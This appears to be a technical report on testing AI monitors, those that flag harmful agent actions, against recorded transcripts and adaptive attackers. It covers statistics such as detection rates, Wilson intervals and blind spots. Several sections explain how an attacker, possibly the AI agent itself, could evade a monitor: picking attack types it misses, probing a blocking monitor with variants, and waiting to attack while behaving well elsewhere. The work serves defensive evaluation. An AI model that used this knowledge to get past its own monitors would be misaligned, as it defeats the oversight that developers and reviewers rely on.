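# Testing AI monitors on recorded transcripts and against attackers who adapt

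## What a monitor is and how recorded transcripts are used to score it

An AI monitor is a program, usually a language model, that reads a record of an AI agent's actions and flags any that look harmful. The cheapest way to test one is to run it on a fixed collection of recorded attacks. A monitor can catch 95% of those but far fewer of the attacks chosen by someone who knows the monitor. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the monitor and tasks the same and measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how they developed the attacks.

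### Agents, transcripts and monitors

An agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives a request, proposes an action (run this command, edit that file), gets the result back and proposes the next action, until it stops. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, write the record of such a run as

τ = (u, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (a_N, o_N))

where u is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the output that came back. This record is the transcript. It may also hold the agent's messages and its written reasoning. Transcripts get long: in 100 runs of security-testing agents that Caldwell and colleagues collected, the number of actions ranged from 6 to 170, with a median of 38.5. Nobody can read such records by hand at the rate agents produce them, so developers put a monitor in between and have people read only what it flags.

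*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by which part of the transcript it sees, at which points it gives a judgement, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score. Two monitors that run on the same language model can differ in all three, so a test result applies to the model and these choices together.

Monitors also differ in when they act. An offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how this usually works inside AI companies. The monitor flags a transcript, then human reviewers judge whether the activity is a real concern and decide how to respond. A blocking monitor checks each action before it runs and can refuse it. In the scheme Caldwell and colleagues study, the agent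 must then propose a different action, or a person steps in.

Offline review doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't undo a deleted database or retrieve data that has already been sent out. *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares offline review with blocking every action until a monitor has checked it. In its simulated deployments, offline review cost much less, but a weaker monitor that blocked gave more safety than a stronger one that only reviewed afterwards. Evaluators can test both kinds of monitor on recorded transcripts. For a blocking monitor, they replay the transcript one action at a time and hide everything that came later.

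### From a recorded set to a score

A recorded set is a fixed collection of labelled transcripts, some harmful and some harmless. Scoring a monitor on it takes four steps.

1. **Collect and label the transcripts.** The harmful ones are mostly synthetic attacks, which evaluators make to depict conduct that they haven't observed in use. They may run an agent under instructions to do harm, set it tasks that tempt it to break a rule, or have a language model write the transcript outright.
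2. **Get a suspicion score for each transcript.** Pramod and colleagues ask the monitor for a number from 1 to 10 and, for most of the models they test, average five answers, since the same model can give different answers to the same text.
3. **Set the threshold on the harmless transcripts.** The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags. Evaluators decide what share of harmless transcripts they can afford to flag, and put the threshold where only that share lies above it.
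4. **Count the harmful transcripts above the threshold.**

The labels in the first step can be wrong. Caldwell and colleagues had five professional penetration testers (people paid to break into systems with permission) judge whether 4,897 agent actions were inside or outside the scope of the job. All five agreed on 88.1% of the actions. A majority vote decided the rest, and any mistakes in those labels carry over into the monitor's score.

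Picking the threshold on the same transcripts used for the final score makes the monitor look better than it is. When Pramod and colleagues set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the share of harmful transcripts of one kind that monitors first flagged at the right moment fell by about 0.12 on average. Sometimes no threshold works well. One monitor in their comparison scored harmless transcripts of another kind so high that even its strictest setting flagged 63% of them.

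From here on, this report uses an invented example with round numbers. A recorded set holds 1,000 harmless transcripts and 200 attacks, 20 each of ten types. The evaluators set the threshold so that the monitor flags 10 of the harmless transcripts. At that threshold, it flags 190 of the attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless transcripts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | 190 | 10 | 200 |

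The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful transcripts that it flags, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. The *miss rate* is the remaining 5%. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags every transcript has a detection rate of 100%. Detection rates also cannot be compared across studies that allow different false positive rates. For example, UK AISI held its monitors to a false positive rate of 1%, while Pramod and colleagues allowed 10%.

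A monitor's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per transcript. Suppose a monitor judges actions one by one and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that, if the errors are independent, a harmless task with ten actions has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty actions, the chance is 64%. In the running example, the unit is always the whole transcript.

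### The area under the curve

Both rates depend on the threshold chosen. If the threshold is above all the scores, the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero; if it is below all of them, the monitor flags everything and both are 100%. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve, the AUC, is a popular one-number summary. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

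There is an equivalent definition that is easier to reason with. Take one harmful and one harmless transcript at random, with scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

The example has 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 such pairs. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the attack has the higher score, with each tie counting as half.

A high AUC can be misleading because it covers every threshold, including those nobody would use. Suppose that 11 of the 1,000 harmless transcripts score higher than every attack, and that every attack scores higher than the other 989. The AUC is then 0.989, out of a maximum of 1. But a threshold that allows at most 10 false alarms has to be higher than every attack's score, so the monitor catches no attacks.

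Something similar happens with real detectors. Gao tested detectors that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), some of them together with the visible text. AUC means the same thing for these detectors. One had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of what it was meant to catch at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms. Another had an AUC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases. The second result is less certain, because Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, and had computed the AUC over single attempts but the detection rate over cases of ten attempts each. The first result has neither problem, and it shows that a monitor with a high AUC can still miss much of what it should catch at the threshold in use.

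Thresholds also don't always keep the same false alarm rate on new data. In the same experiment with the 38 cases, thresholds that Gao had chosen to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new data.

### Why the false positive rate must be low

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is strict depends on how many transcripts the monitor reads. If agents produce 100,000 harmless transcripts a day, a 1% rate means 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 83 hours to read at five minutes each. That volume is realistic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months, or roughly 100,000 a day or more.

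The alarms are also nearly all false, even though the monitor is exactly as good as it was in the test. In the recorded set, 190 of the 200 flagged transcripts were attacks, so a flag was right 95% of the time. Now suppose that the day's traffic includes 10 harmful transcripts. The monitor flags 9.5 of them on average, along with the 1,000 harmless ones, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if a share p of all transcripts is harmful, D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

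P(harmful | flagged) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, F dominates the result. D hardly matters, since it can't exceed 1.

Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. He calculated that even if a detector never misses, its false positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson worried less about the hours spent checking false alarms than about security officers learning to ignore alarms after repeatedly finding nothing. He makes clear that his event counts were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

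Evaluators who want a realistic test hold the false positive rate at 1% or below, where the detection rate is usually lower. The recorded set may be too small to measure how much lower. In the example, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single harmless transcript out of 1,000, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

This arithmetic is also why evaluators prefer detection and false positive rates to measures that combine results from harmful and harmless transcripts. Adding more attacks to the set doesn't change those two rates, but it does change the share of flags that are correct, and therefore the F1 score, a common average of that share and the detection rate. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because harmful conduct, which is rare in the world, is common in their benchmark.

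### Why developers use recorded sets

There are few real attacks by AI agents to learn from, and none by a new agent before it is deployed. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks. Using recorded transcripts for these tests has several advantages over running a fresh agent against the monitor each time.

Testing monitors on recorded transcripts is cheap. Caldwell and colleagues replayed their 100 transcripts to eight language models acting as monitors, each with five different amounts of context. The resulting 195,880 judgements cost about $812 in total, or less than half a cent each. The experts' labelling was the expensive part, but it doesn't have to be repeated for the next monitor.

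Recorded transcripts are also the same for every monitor. An agent given the same task twice will seldom do the same thing both times, so if two monitors each watch their own fresh runs, a difference between their scores may come from the runs. If they score the same recorded transcripts, the difference comes from the monitors, apart from some randomness in their answers. The scores can also be reused. Pramod and colleagues stored every score their monitors gave, so anyone can try a different threshold or measure later without running a model again.

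Researchers can also test a monitor on transcripts without running a dangerous agent. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a language model wrote both the agent's messages and the tool outputs, so no command ran on a real system.

All of these advantages depend on the transcripts staying fixed, which is harmless as long as the conduct the monitor must catch doesn't depend on the monitor. An agent that breaks a rule because it is too eager to finish its task isn't trying to evade the monitor, so a recorded set with enough such cases measures how well the monitor catches them. Pramod and colleagues make the same distinction, treating a good result on their benchmark as a sign that a monitor will catch unintended breaches of a security policy, but as no evidence of how it would perform against an intentional adversary.

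### The adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of a particular monitor, or feedback from it, to choose or change attacks. The attacker may be a person misusing the agent, an outsider who plants instructions in a web page that the agent will read, or the AI system itself, if it has aims that its developer doesn't share. Even an unskilled attacker is adaptive if they exploit one thing they know the monitor misses, but skill alone doesn't make an attacker adaptive.

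Such an attacker can *choose among existing attacks*, which requires only some idea of which ones the monitor tends to miss. In the running example, the detection rate is 95% whether the ten misses are spread evenly over the ten types or all fall on one type, but an attacker who can choose does much better in the second case by using that type. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by breaking down the results on the recorded set by type.

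The attacker can also *revise an attack after feedback*. A blocking monitor gives feedback because the agent finds out that its action didn't go through. Caldwell and colleagues point out that the agent can then try variations of the rejected action, and that a monitor that keeps no record of earlier attempts is easy to probe this way. An offline monitor reveals less while the agent is working, so blocking is safer in one respect but gives the attacker more information. Whatever the source of the feedback, the revised attack is a new transcript that isn't in the recorded set, so no breakdown of the old results will show how the monitor would have scored it.

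Finally, the attacker can *choose when to act*. Axelsson mentions old lore that the time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms and have stopped paying attention. An AI agent that handles thousands of tasks can choose one for its attack and behave perfectly on the rest. Evaluators chose the moment of each recorded attack, so the 95% is an average that includes occasions on which a patient attacker would have done nothing.

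## The statistics of a fixed set of attacks

In the running example, the monitor flags 190 of 200 recorded attacks, or 95%. This figure estimates how often the monitor would flag new attacks made in the same way, with the same attacking model, the same instructions and the same ten types in equal numbers. There is no single detection rate for attacks in general, because the rate depends on how the attacks are produced.

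Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain this by asking who moves first. If attackers choose a method without reference to the defender's model, their attacks come from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample for testing and even training. But if the method depends on the defender's model, changing the model changes the attacks, so there is no fixed distribution to sample. Gilmer and colleagues had mostly image classifiers in mind, but the argument applies equally to monitors. Standard testing assumes that the data in use will come from the same source as the test data, which isn't true when attackers adapt.

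So the 95% can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. The 200 attacks may be a lucky or unlucky sample from their source, which is the only one of these errors that a confidence interval accounts for. The attacks that matter may also come from a different source.

### How much luck can change the score

The usual tool for a rate like this is the Wilson interval, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, trace to a paper of 1927. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of attacks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

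( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p̂ = 0.95 and n = 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. If the evaluators repeated the exercise many times, with 200 new attacks each time, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true detection rate.

Textbooks teach a simpler interval, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which here gives 92.0% to 98.0%. This interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%, which is where a good monitor's error rates are. Brown and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The simple 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time when the sample size is 591, but only 79.2% of the time when it is 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples of size 592 contain exactly one event, and the interval for those samples ends just below 0.5%.

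If the monitor misses nothing, the simple interval shrinks to 100% plus or minus zero, which wrongly suggests certainty, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They accept that such cases may be rare, but found the simple interval unreliable more generally. In their simulations with 100 test items, simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the same choice for yes/no results after its own simulations.

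The calculation is even easier for a monitor that missed no attacks in the test. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so for small m the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons reporting operations without a complication, for samples of more than 30. If the monitor had flagged all 200 attacks, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below about 1.5%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would need 3,000 attacks without a miss.

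The false positive rate has an interval too. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless transcripts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. A developer who expects 1,000 false alarms a day from 100,000 harmless transcripts could therefore get anywhere from about 540 to 1,830.

All of this assumes that the attacks are independent, but synthetic attacks often aren't. To get 200 attacks, evaluators may write 20 plans and have a language model produce ten variants of each. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If a passage is hard for a model, the model will tend to get all of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags either all ten variants of a plan or none, the 200 attacks provide only as much information as 20. A detection rate of 95% then has a Wilson interval from 76% to 99%. If the monitor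 catches every attack, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 15%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent attacks would give. Evaluators who report an interval should also say how many separate plans the attacks came from.

### When the attacker chooses the mix

Suppose that the evaluators break down their ten misses by type and find this:

| Attack types | Attacks | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
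| Types 1 to 8 | 160 | 0 | 0% |
| Type 9 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Type 10 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All types | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Take these observed rates as the true ones for the moment. Call the miss rate on type i mᵢ, and let qᵢ be the probability that an attacker uses type i. The overall miss rate is then

M = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q₁₀m₁₀

The evaluators made equal numbers of each type, so every q in their test was 1/10 and M was 5%. An attacker has no reason to use the same proportions. *Attack selection* means choosing the attacks that the monitor is least likely to flag, which in this formula means moving probability to the types with high miss rates. M is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest mᵢ, and it equals the largest mᵢ when the attacker uses only the type with that miss rate. Here, using only type 10 raises the miss rate from 5% to 40%.

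A small change in the mix of attacks can make the interval misleading. If type 10 makes up 20% of attacks instead of 10%, and the other nine types share the rest equally, the detection rate drops to 91.1%, the bottom of the Wilson interval. If type 10 makes up half of the attacks, the detection rate is 79.4%. Collecting more attacks in the original proportions wouldn't help. With 20,000 of them, the interval would narrow to between 94.7% and 95.3%, but the monitor would still miss 40% of type 10. Like the Wilson interval, the rule of three assumes that future attacks will come in the recorded proportions.

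The formula comes from work on a more general problem, in which a classifier is used on a different mixture of cases from the one it was trained on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the worst case over all mixtures of a set of groups and note that it equals the error on the worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical data, where the groups are patients who had different combinations of tests, and the mixture shifts without an adversary as clinical practice changes. The only difference with an attacker is that the attacker deliberately pushes the mixture towards the worst group.

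Large gaps between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group are common in ordinary classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues trained one to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. On new photographs it was 97.3% accurate overall but 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier for hair colour was 94.8% accurate overall and 41.1% on its worst group, and one that judged whether two sentences agreed was 82.5% accurate overall and 65.7% on its worst group. All three had been at least 99.9% accurate on their worst group in the training data, so a developer who checked only that data would have found no weakness. Monitors tuned on their own test set carry a similar risk. These classifiers aren't monitors and nobody was attacking them, but they show that a classifier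 can score above 90% overall and still do very badly on one group.

The attacker's whole advantage here comes from information. An attacker who picks a type at random and sticks to it gets past the monitor 5% of the time on average, the same rate as in the recorded set. One who wrongly believes that type 3 is the weak type gets past less often than that. To reach 40%, the attacker has to know or guess that type 10 is the weak type, but doesn't need to know that its miss rate is 40%.

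The attacker may also have a goal other than going unflagged, such as doing damage. Suppose a successful type 9 attack does ten times as much damage as a successful type 10 attack. If a type 10 success counts as one unit of damage, an attempt at type 9 does 0.10 × 10 = 1 unit on average, and an attempt at type 10 does 0.4. An attacker who wants to do damage would then choose type 9, and the monitor would catch 90% of the attempts. Evaluators who can roughly estimate the damage from each type should therefore look at the miss rate multiplied by the damage, as well as the miss rate alone.

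The miss rate could exceed 40%, because each mᵢ is an average over a type that the evaluators defined. The monitor missed eight of the 20 attacks of type 10. An attacker who knew what set those eight apart could use only attacks like them, and the miss rate could approach 100%. The formula also leaves out attacks of any eleventh type. Allowing for every possible distribution of attacks isn't useful, though. Sagawa and colleagues warn that it leads to preparation for implausible cases, and if each recorded attack counts as its own type, any monitor with a single repeatable miss has a worst case of 100%. The 40% figure is right for an attacker who can choose among the recorded types but can't tell the attacks within a type apart and doesn't invent new attacks.

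### Telling a blind spot from bad luck

A *blind spot* is a kind of harmful conduct that the monitor misses at a rate far above its average. The breakdown by type can reveal blind spots, but it also produces false ones.

If the monitor has no blind spots and misses 5% of every attack type, a test with 20 attacks for each of ten types will produce one miss per type on average. By chance, some types will have none and others two or three. The worst type will have 2.7 misses on average, a miss rate of about 13%. In more than half of such tests, at least one type will have three or more misses. An evaluator who reports the worst type's miss rate without further checks will therefore usually report a weakness that isn't there.

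Finer categories make this worse. If the evaluators split the same 200 attacks into 20 types of ten, the worst type's measured miss rate averages about 21%, although the monitor hasn't changed. With 200 attacks for each of the original ten types, it would average about 7.5%. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analysed this effect in studies of whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. Measures that compare the best or worst group with the others are too high on average, even if the model performs identically for every group, and the error is largest when some groups are small. In one real dataset, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups that disappeared after correction for this bias.

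When researchers pick the most extreme result and estimate its size from the same data, the estimate tends to be exaggerated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the exaggeration can be large even if the effect is real. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which a treatment harmed some patients, and used three methods to search for the harmed subgroup. It measured harm with the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly bad outcomes occur with and without the treatment. The estimates were 57% to 63% too high for the subgroups the methods picked, but only 5% to 13% too high for the true subgroup, which researchers running a real trial wouldn't know in advance.

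In the running example, luck isn't a plausible explanation for type 10's eight misses out of 20. If every type had a 5% miss rate, only about one test in 35,000 would include a type with that many misses or more. But the evaluators still know little about how large the blind spot is, since the Wilson interval for 8 out of 20 runs from 22% to 61%. Type 9's 10% miss rate is no evidence of a blind spot, because at a uniform miss rate of 5%, two or three of the ten types would be expected to have at least two misses.

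The monitor may also miss some attacks of the eight types that had no misses in the test. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. For a type with no misses in 20 attacks, it gives an upper limit of 15% on the miss rate (the exact figure is 14%, as the rule is only approximate for so few attacks). One of these eight types could easily be harder for the monitor than type 9. Pooling them gives 160 attacks without a miss and a limit of 1.9%, but this limit applies to their average miss rate, and the attacker can again choose among them. To show that the miss rate is below 1% for each of the ten types, the evaluators would need about 300 attacks per type without a miss, or 3,000 in all.

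Evaluators can guard against false blind spots by using the recorded set only to pick the suspicious types, then measuring those types on fresh transcripts. They might make 100 new attacks of type 10. If the monitor misses 40 of them, the interval for its miss rate narrows to between 31% and 50%, and the winner's curse no longer applies because the new transcripts played no part in the choice of type. If the earlier misses on type 10 were only due to chance, the monitor would miss about five. The new attacks have to be new plans, since running the monitor again on the old transcripts would only show how much its answers vary.

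Evaluators could also split the recorded set, using half to find the worst type of attack and half to measure it. In the simulations in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), data splitting gave valid intervals but was much worse at picking the right candidates, because it used only half of the data to pick them. The paper proposes a correction that uses all of the data and adds some randomness to the choice. A developer who can make more synthetic attacks needs this correction less, because they can confirm a blind spot by testing the monitor on new transcripts.

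### Repeated tries

So far, each attack has been a single attempt. Attackers may get several attempts, which raises their chance of success, while some harms need several actions to go unflagged, which lowers it.

Start with an attacker who prepares 20 candidate attacks, can see the monitor's verdict on each before using any of them, and then uses one that the monitor doesn't flag. If each has an independent 5% chance of going unflagged, the chance that at least one does is

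1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

The monitor is the same one that catches 95% of attacks, and the attacker hasn't learned anything about its weaknesses beyond these 20 verdicts.

This result depends on the attacker seeing the monitor's verdicts without consequences. An attacker who has to carry out each attempt for real will trigger 19 flags on average before an attempt goes unflagged. The chance of success then depends on both the detection rate and how quickly people respond to flags. If the developer reliably stops the agent at the first flag, the attacker gets one try and a 5% chance. If the developer acts only on the third flag, the attacker gets up to three tries and a 14% chance.

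A harm might require three separate actions, each leaving its own transcript for the monitor to check. If the monitor misses each one with probability 0.05 and the misses are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Both figures depend heavily on the misses being independent, and in the running example they clearly aren't. Nearly all of the misses belong to type 10, so an attack of the same type as a missed one is much more likely to be missed too. If the attacker's goal determines the type, so that all 20 candidates, or all three actions, are of the same type, the calculation has to use each type's own miss rate.

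| | Independent, 5% each | All of one type, picked at random | All of type 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 candidates goes unflagged | 64% | 19% | over 99.9% |
| All three actions go unflagged | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 154 | 1 in 16 |

The middle column shows averages over the ten types. For types 1 to 8, the chance is zero in both rows. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for type 9, and it is nearly certain for type 10, so the average over all ten types is 19%. The chance that three actions all go unflagged is 0.1³ for type 9 and 0.4³ for type 10, so the average over all ten types is 0.65%.

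If misses are correlated rather than independent, the attacker gains less from having 20 candidates but can complete the three-step harm more easily. Only one candidate has to succeed, so later candidates add little if they all tend to fail together. The three-step harm requires every action to go unflagged, and correlation makes the other misses more likely once the first has occurred. With perfect correlation, the chance that at least one candidate succeeds and the chance that all three actions go unflagged would both be 5%.

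Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematical problems. On any one problem, the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this probability over all problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had such a small chance of success per attempt that even many attempts didn't solve them. Putting the average single-attempt success rate into the formula would therefore have overestimated the effect of repetition. Evaluators of monitors should instead apply the formula to each type separately and then average the results.

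An attacker who isn't tied to one type can avoid the problem by spreading the candidates across types. With two candidates of each of the ten types, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 1 − 0.9² × 0.6², or 71%. This is higher than the 64% for independent candidates, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which type the monitor misses most often. An attacker who sees the verdicts also learns that type 10 is the one to use next time.

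The recorded 95% therefore overstates how well the monitor would do against an attacker who can find out what it misses before taking any risk. It understates this when a harm needs several actions that the monitor judges separately, or when the only attacks that would achieve the attacker's goal are of types the monitor catches well. It also understates how likely a developer is to notice an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If such an agent produces ten harmful transcripts of type 10 and the misses within the type are independent, the chance that the monitor flags none of them is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. But an agent that repeats a trick the monitor always misses could produce a thousand such transcripts without being flagged.

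Both effects can occur in the same attack. Suppose a harm needs three unflagged actions, and the attacker can see the verdicts on 20 independent candidates for each. The attacker then has a 64% chance of finding at least one unflagged candidate for any given action, and a chance of 0.64³, or about 26%, of finding one for all three. Without seeing the verdicts, the chance would be 1 in 8,000.

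## What the attacker is assumed to know, and why evaluators assume the worst

An attacker who knows which attacks a monitor tends to miss will get past it far more often than one who doesn't. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much to let their test attackers know. Cryptographers faced the same decision in the nineteenth century, and came to design ciphers as if the enemy already had a full description of them.

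### Kerckhoffs's principle and the key

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. One is that the system must not need to be kept secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that the correspondents can remember the key and change it at will. The key is a small piece of information, often a word, that determines how the system scrambles a particular message. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

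He objected on practical grounds to relying on secret tables, code dictionaries and machines, because every officer who sends messages needs them. If too many people hold such a secret, any engagement that one of them takes part in can compromise it, even if nobody is disloyal. He recalled that a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite the principle often forget the part about replacing the key.

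Most of what a developer might keep secret about a monitor is more like the code dictionary than the key. This includes the language model it runs on, its instructions, its threshold and the list of attacks it tends to miss. Many employees need this information for their work, and replacing any of it is slow. If the developer changes the instructions, for example, they have to set the threshold and score the monitor again. A new monitor that runs on the same language model may also miss the same attacks.

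The closest thing to a cipher's key is a random choice that the developer can redo at any time, such as which unflagged transcripts people will read anyway, or which of several monitors will check a transcript. An attacker can know the whole procedure without knowing what was chosen. But this key is weak, because an attacker who guesses which of two monitors will read a transcript has a one in two chance of being right, compared with one in a billion for a cipher with a billion possible keys.

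### Goal, knowledge and capability

Saying that an attacker "knows the defence" doesn't fully describe the attacker. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They had spam filters, fingerprint readers and network intrusion detectors in mind, but each part of the description also applies to attackers facing AI monitors.

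| | For a classifier | For an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get malicious cases accepted, cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable, or extract private information | Complete a particular sabotage unflagged, get any harm through, or swamp the reviewers with false alarms |
| Knowledge | Training data, features, learning algorithm, learned parameters, verdicts on past cases | Transcripts used for tuning, parts of the transcript that the monitor reads, underlying model, instructions and threshold, past flags |
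| Capability | Change the training data or only new cases; how many cases, which features and by how much | Influence the monitor's training data or only the agent's own transcripts; which actions the agent can change without spoiling the attack |

Once evaluators have fixed all three, they can look for the attack that best serves the goal within those limits. The limits matter because they rule out changes that avoid detection but defeat the purpose of the attack. For example, a spammer can get any message past a filter by deleting the advertisement, but then gains nothing by sending it.

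Biggio and colleagues developed this framework because the usual way of testing a classifier doesn't work when an opponent can change the data. In cross-validation, a designer splits the collected data into, for example, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples. But all ten parts come from the same collection, so however the designer splits it, the test won't reproduce the attacks of someone who responds to the finished classifier.

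Their alternative is to add simulated attacks to the test. Suppose that the attacker manipulates a share a of the malicious cases. The distribution of malicious cases is then

p(x) = a · p_attack(x) + (1 − a) · p_collected(x)

Cross-validation sets a to zero. To estimate performance under attack, the evaluator chooses a value for a and generates cases from p_attack by working out what the assumed attacker would do to this classifier. If the designer changes the classifier, the evaluator has to generate the attacks again.

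One of their tests used eight spam filters, trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. Each filter adds up a weight for every word it recognises and blocks the email if the total is too high. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could change a limited number of words per message, by inserting words typical of legitimate email or disguising those typical of spam. The best attack is easy to compute, because the spammer just makes the changes that lower the total most. On unaltered email, the eight filters performed too similarly for a designer to choose between them. Under attack they got worse at very different rates, and one clearly did better than the rest, although changing 30 to 50 words per message got all the spam past any of them.

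An attacker who knows little can be dangerous. Biggio and colleagues also examined a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepted one impostor in 1,000. The simulated attackers knew whom to impersonate and which two traits the system used, but not how it combined them, and they got no feedback. An impostor got in 10% of the time with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of the time with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The researchers concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. But that assumption concerns the attackers' ability to copy a trait, and keeping the system's design secret wouldn't have helped.

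A more secure detector is sometimes less accurate when it isn't under attack. In the third test, the attacker added misleading examples to the training data of an intrusion detector, which was tested with two settings. One setting did slightly better without an attack, but it became the worse of the two once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker. The other setting's performance barely changed until that share exceeded 30%.

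### A game in which the defender moves first

Simulating an attack on a finished classifier gives the attacker one move. *Adversarial Classification* goes further and makes it a game. In it, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) give the classifier and its adversary their own costs and gains. The adversary pays to change a message and gains if the filter lets it through. Let x be a message that the filter would block, x* the cheapest altered version that it would accept, W(x, x*) the cost of the alteration and G the gain from getting through. The adversary's best policy is then

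send x* if W(x, x*) < G, and otherwise leave x unchanged.

The designer first builds a filter assuming that nobody will tamper with the messages. The adversary responds, and the designer then builds a new filter that accounts for this response. In spam experiments, such a filter could do much better than a standard one.

Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium instead, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They decided against it because computing one is generally infeasible. With ten yes/no features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into spam and legitimate email. The approach also requires assuming that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic.

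Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the defender think ahead before making the first move. They treated spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. This fits monitors well, because a developer deploys a monitor and then leaves it in place while attackers respond to it. Suppose that the attacker simply wants to go unflagged, and write M(d, a) for the miss rate when the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a. The defender's problem is then

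min over d of ( max over a of M(d, a) )

A score on a recorded set is M(d, a) for one mixture of attacks that the evaluators chose. It leaves out the inner maximum, which is the attacker's response.

A small invented game shows how much this matters. A reviewer has time to focus on only one attack type, A or B. The reviewer detects 90% of attacks of the chosen type and 30% of the other, and so misses 10% and 70% respectively.

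| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
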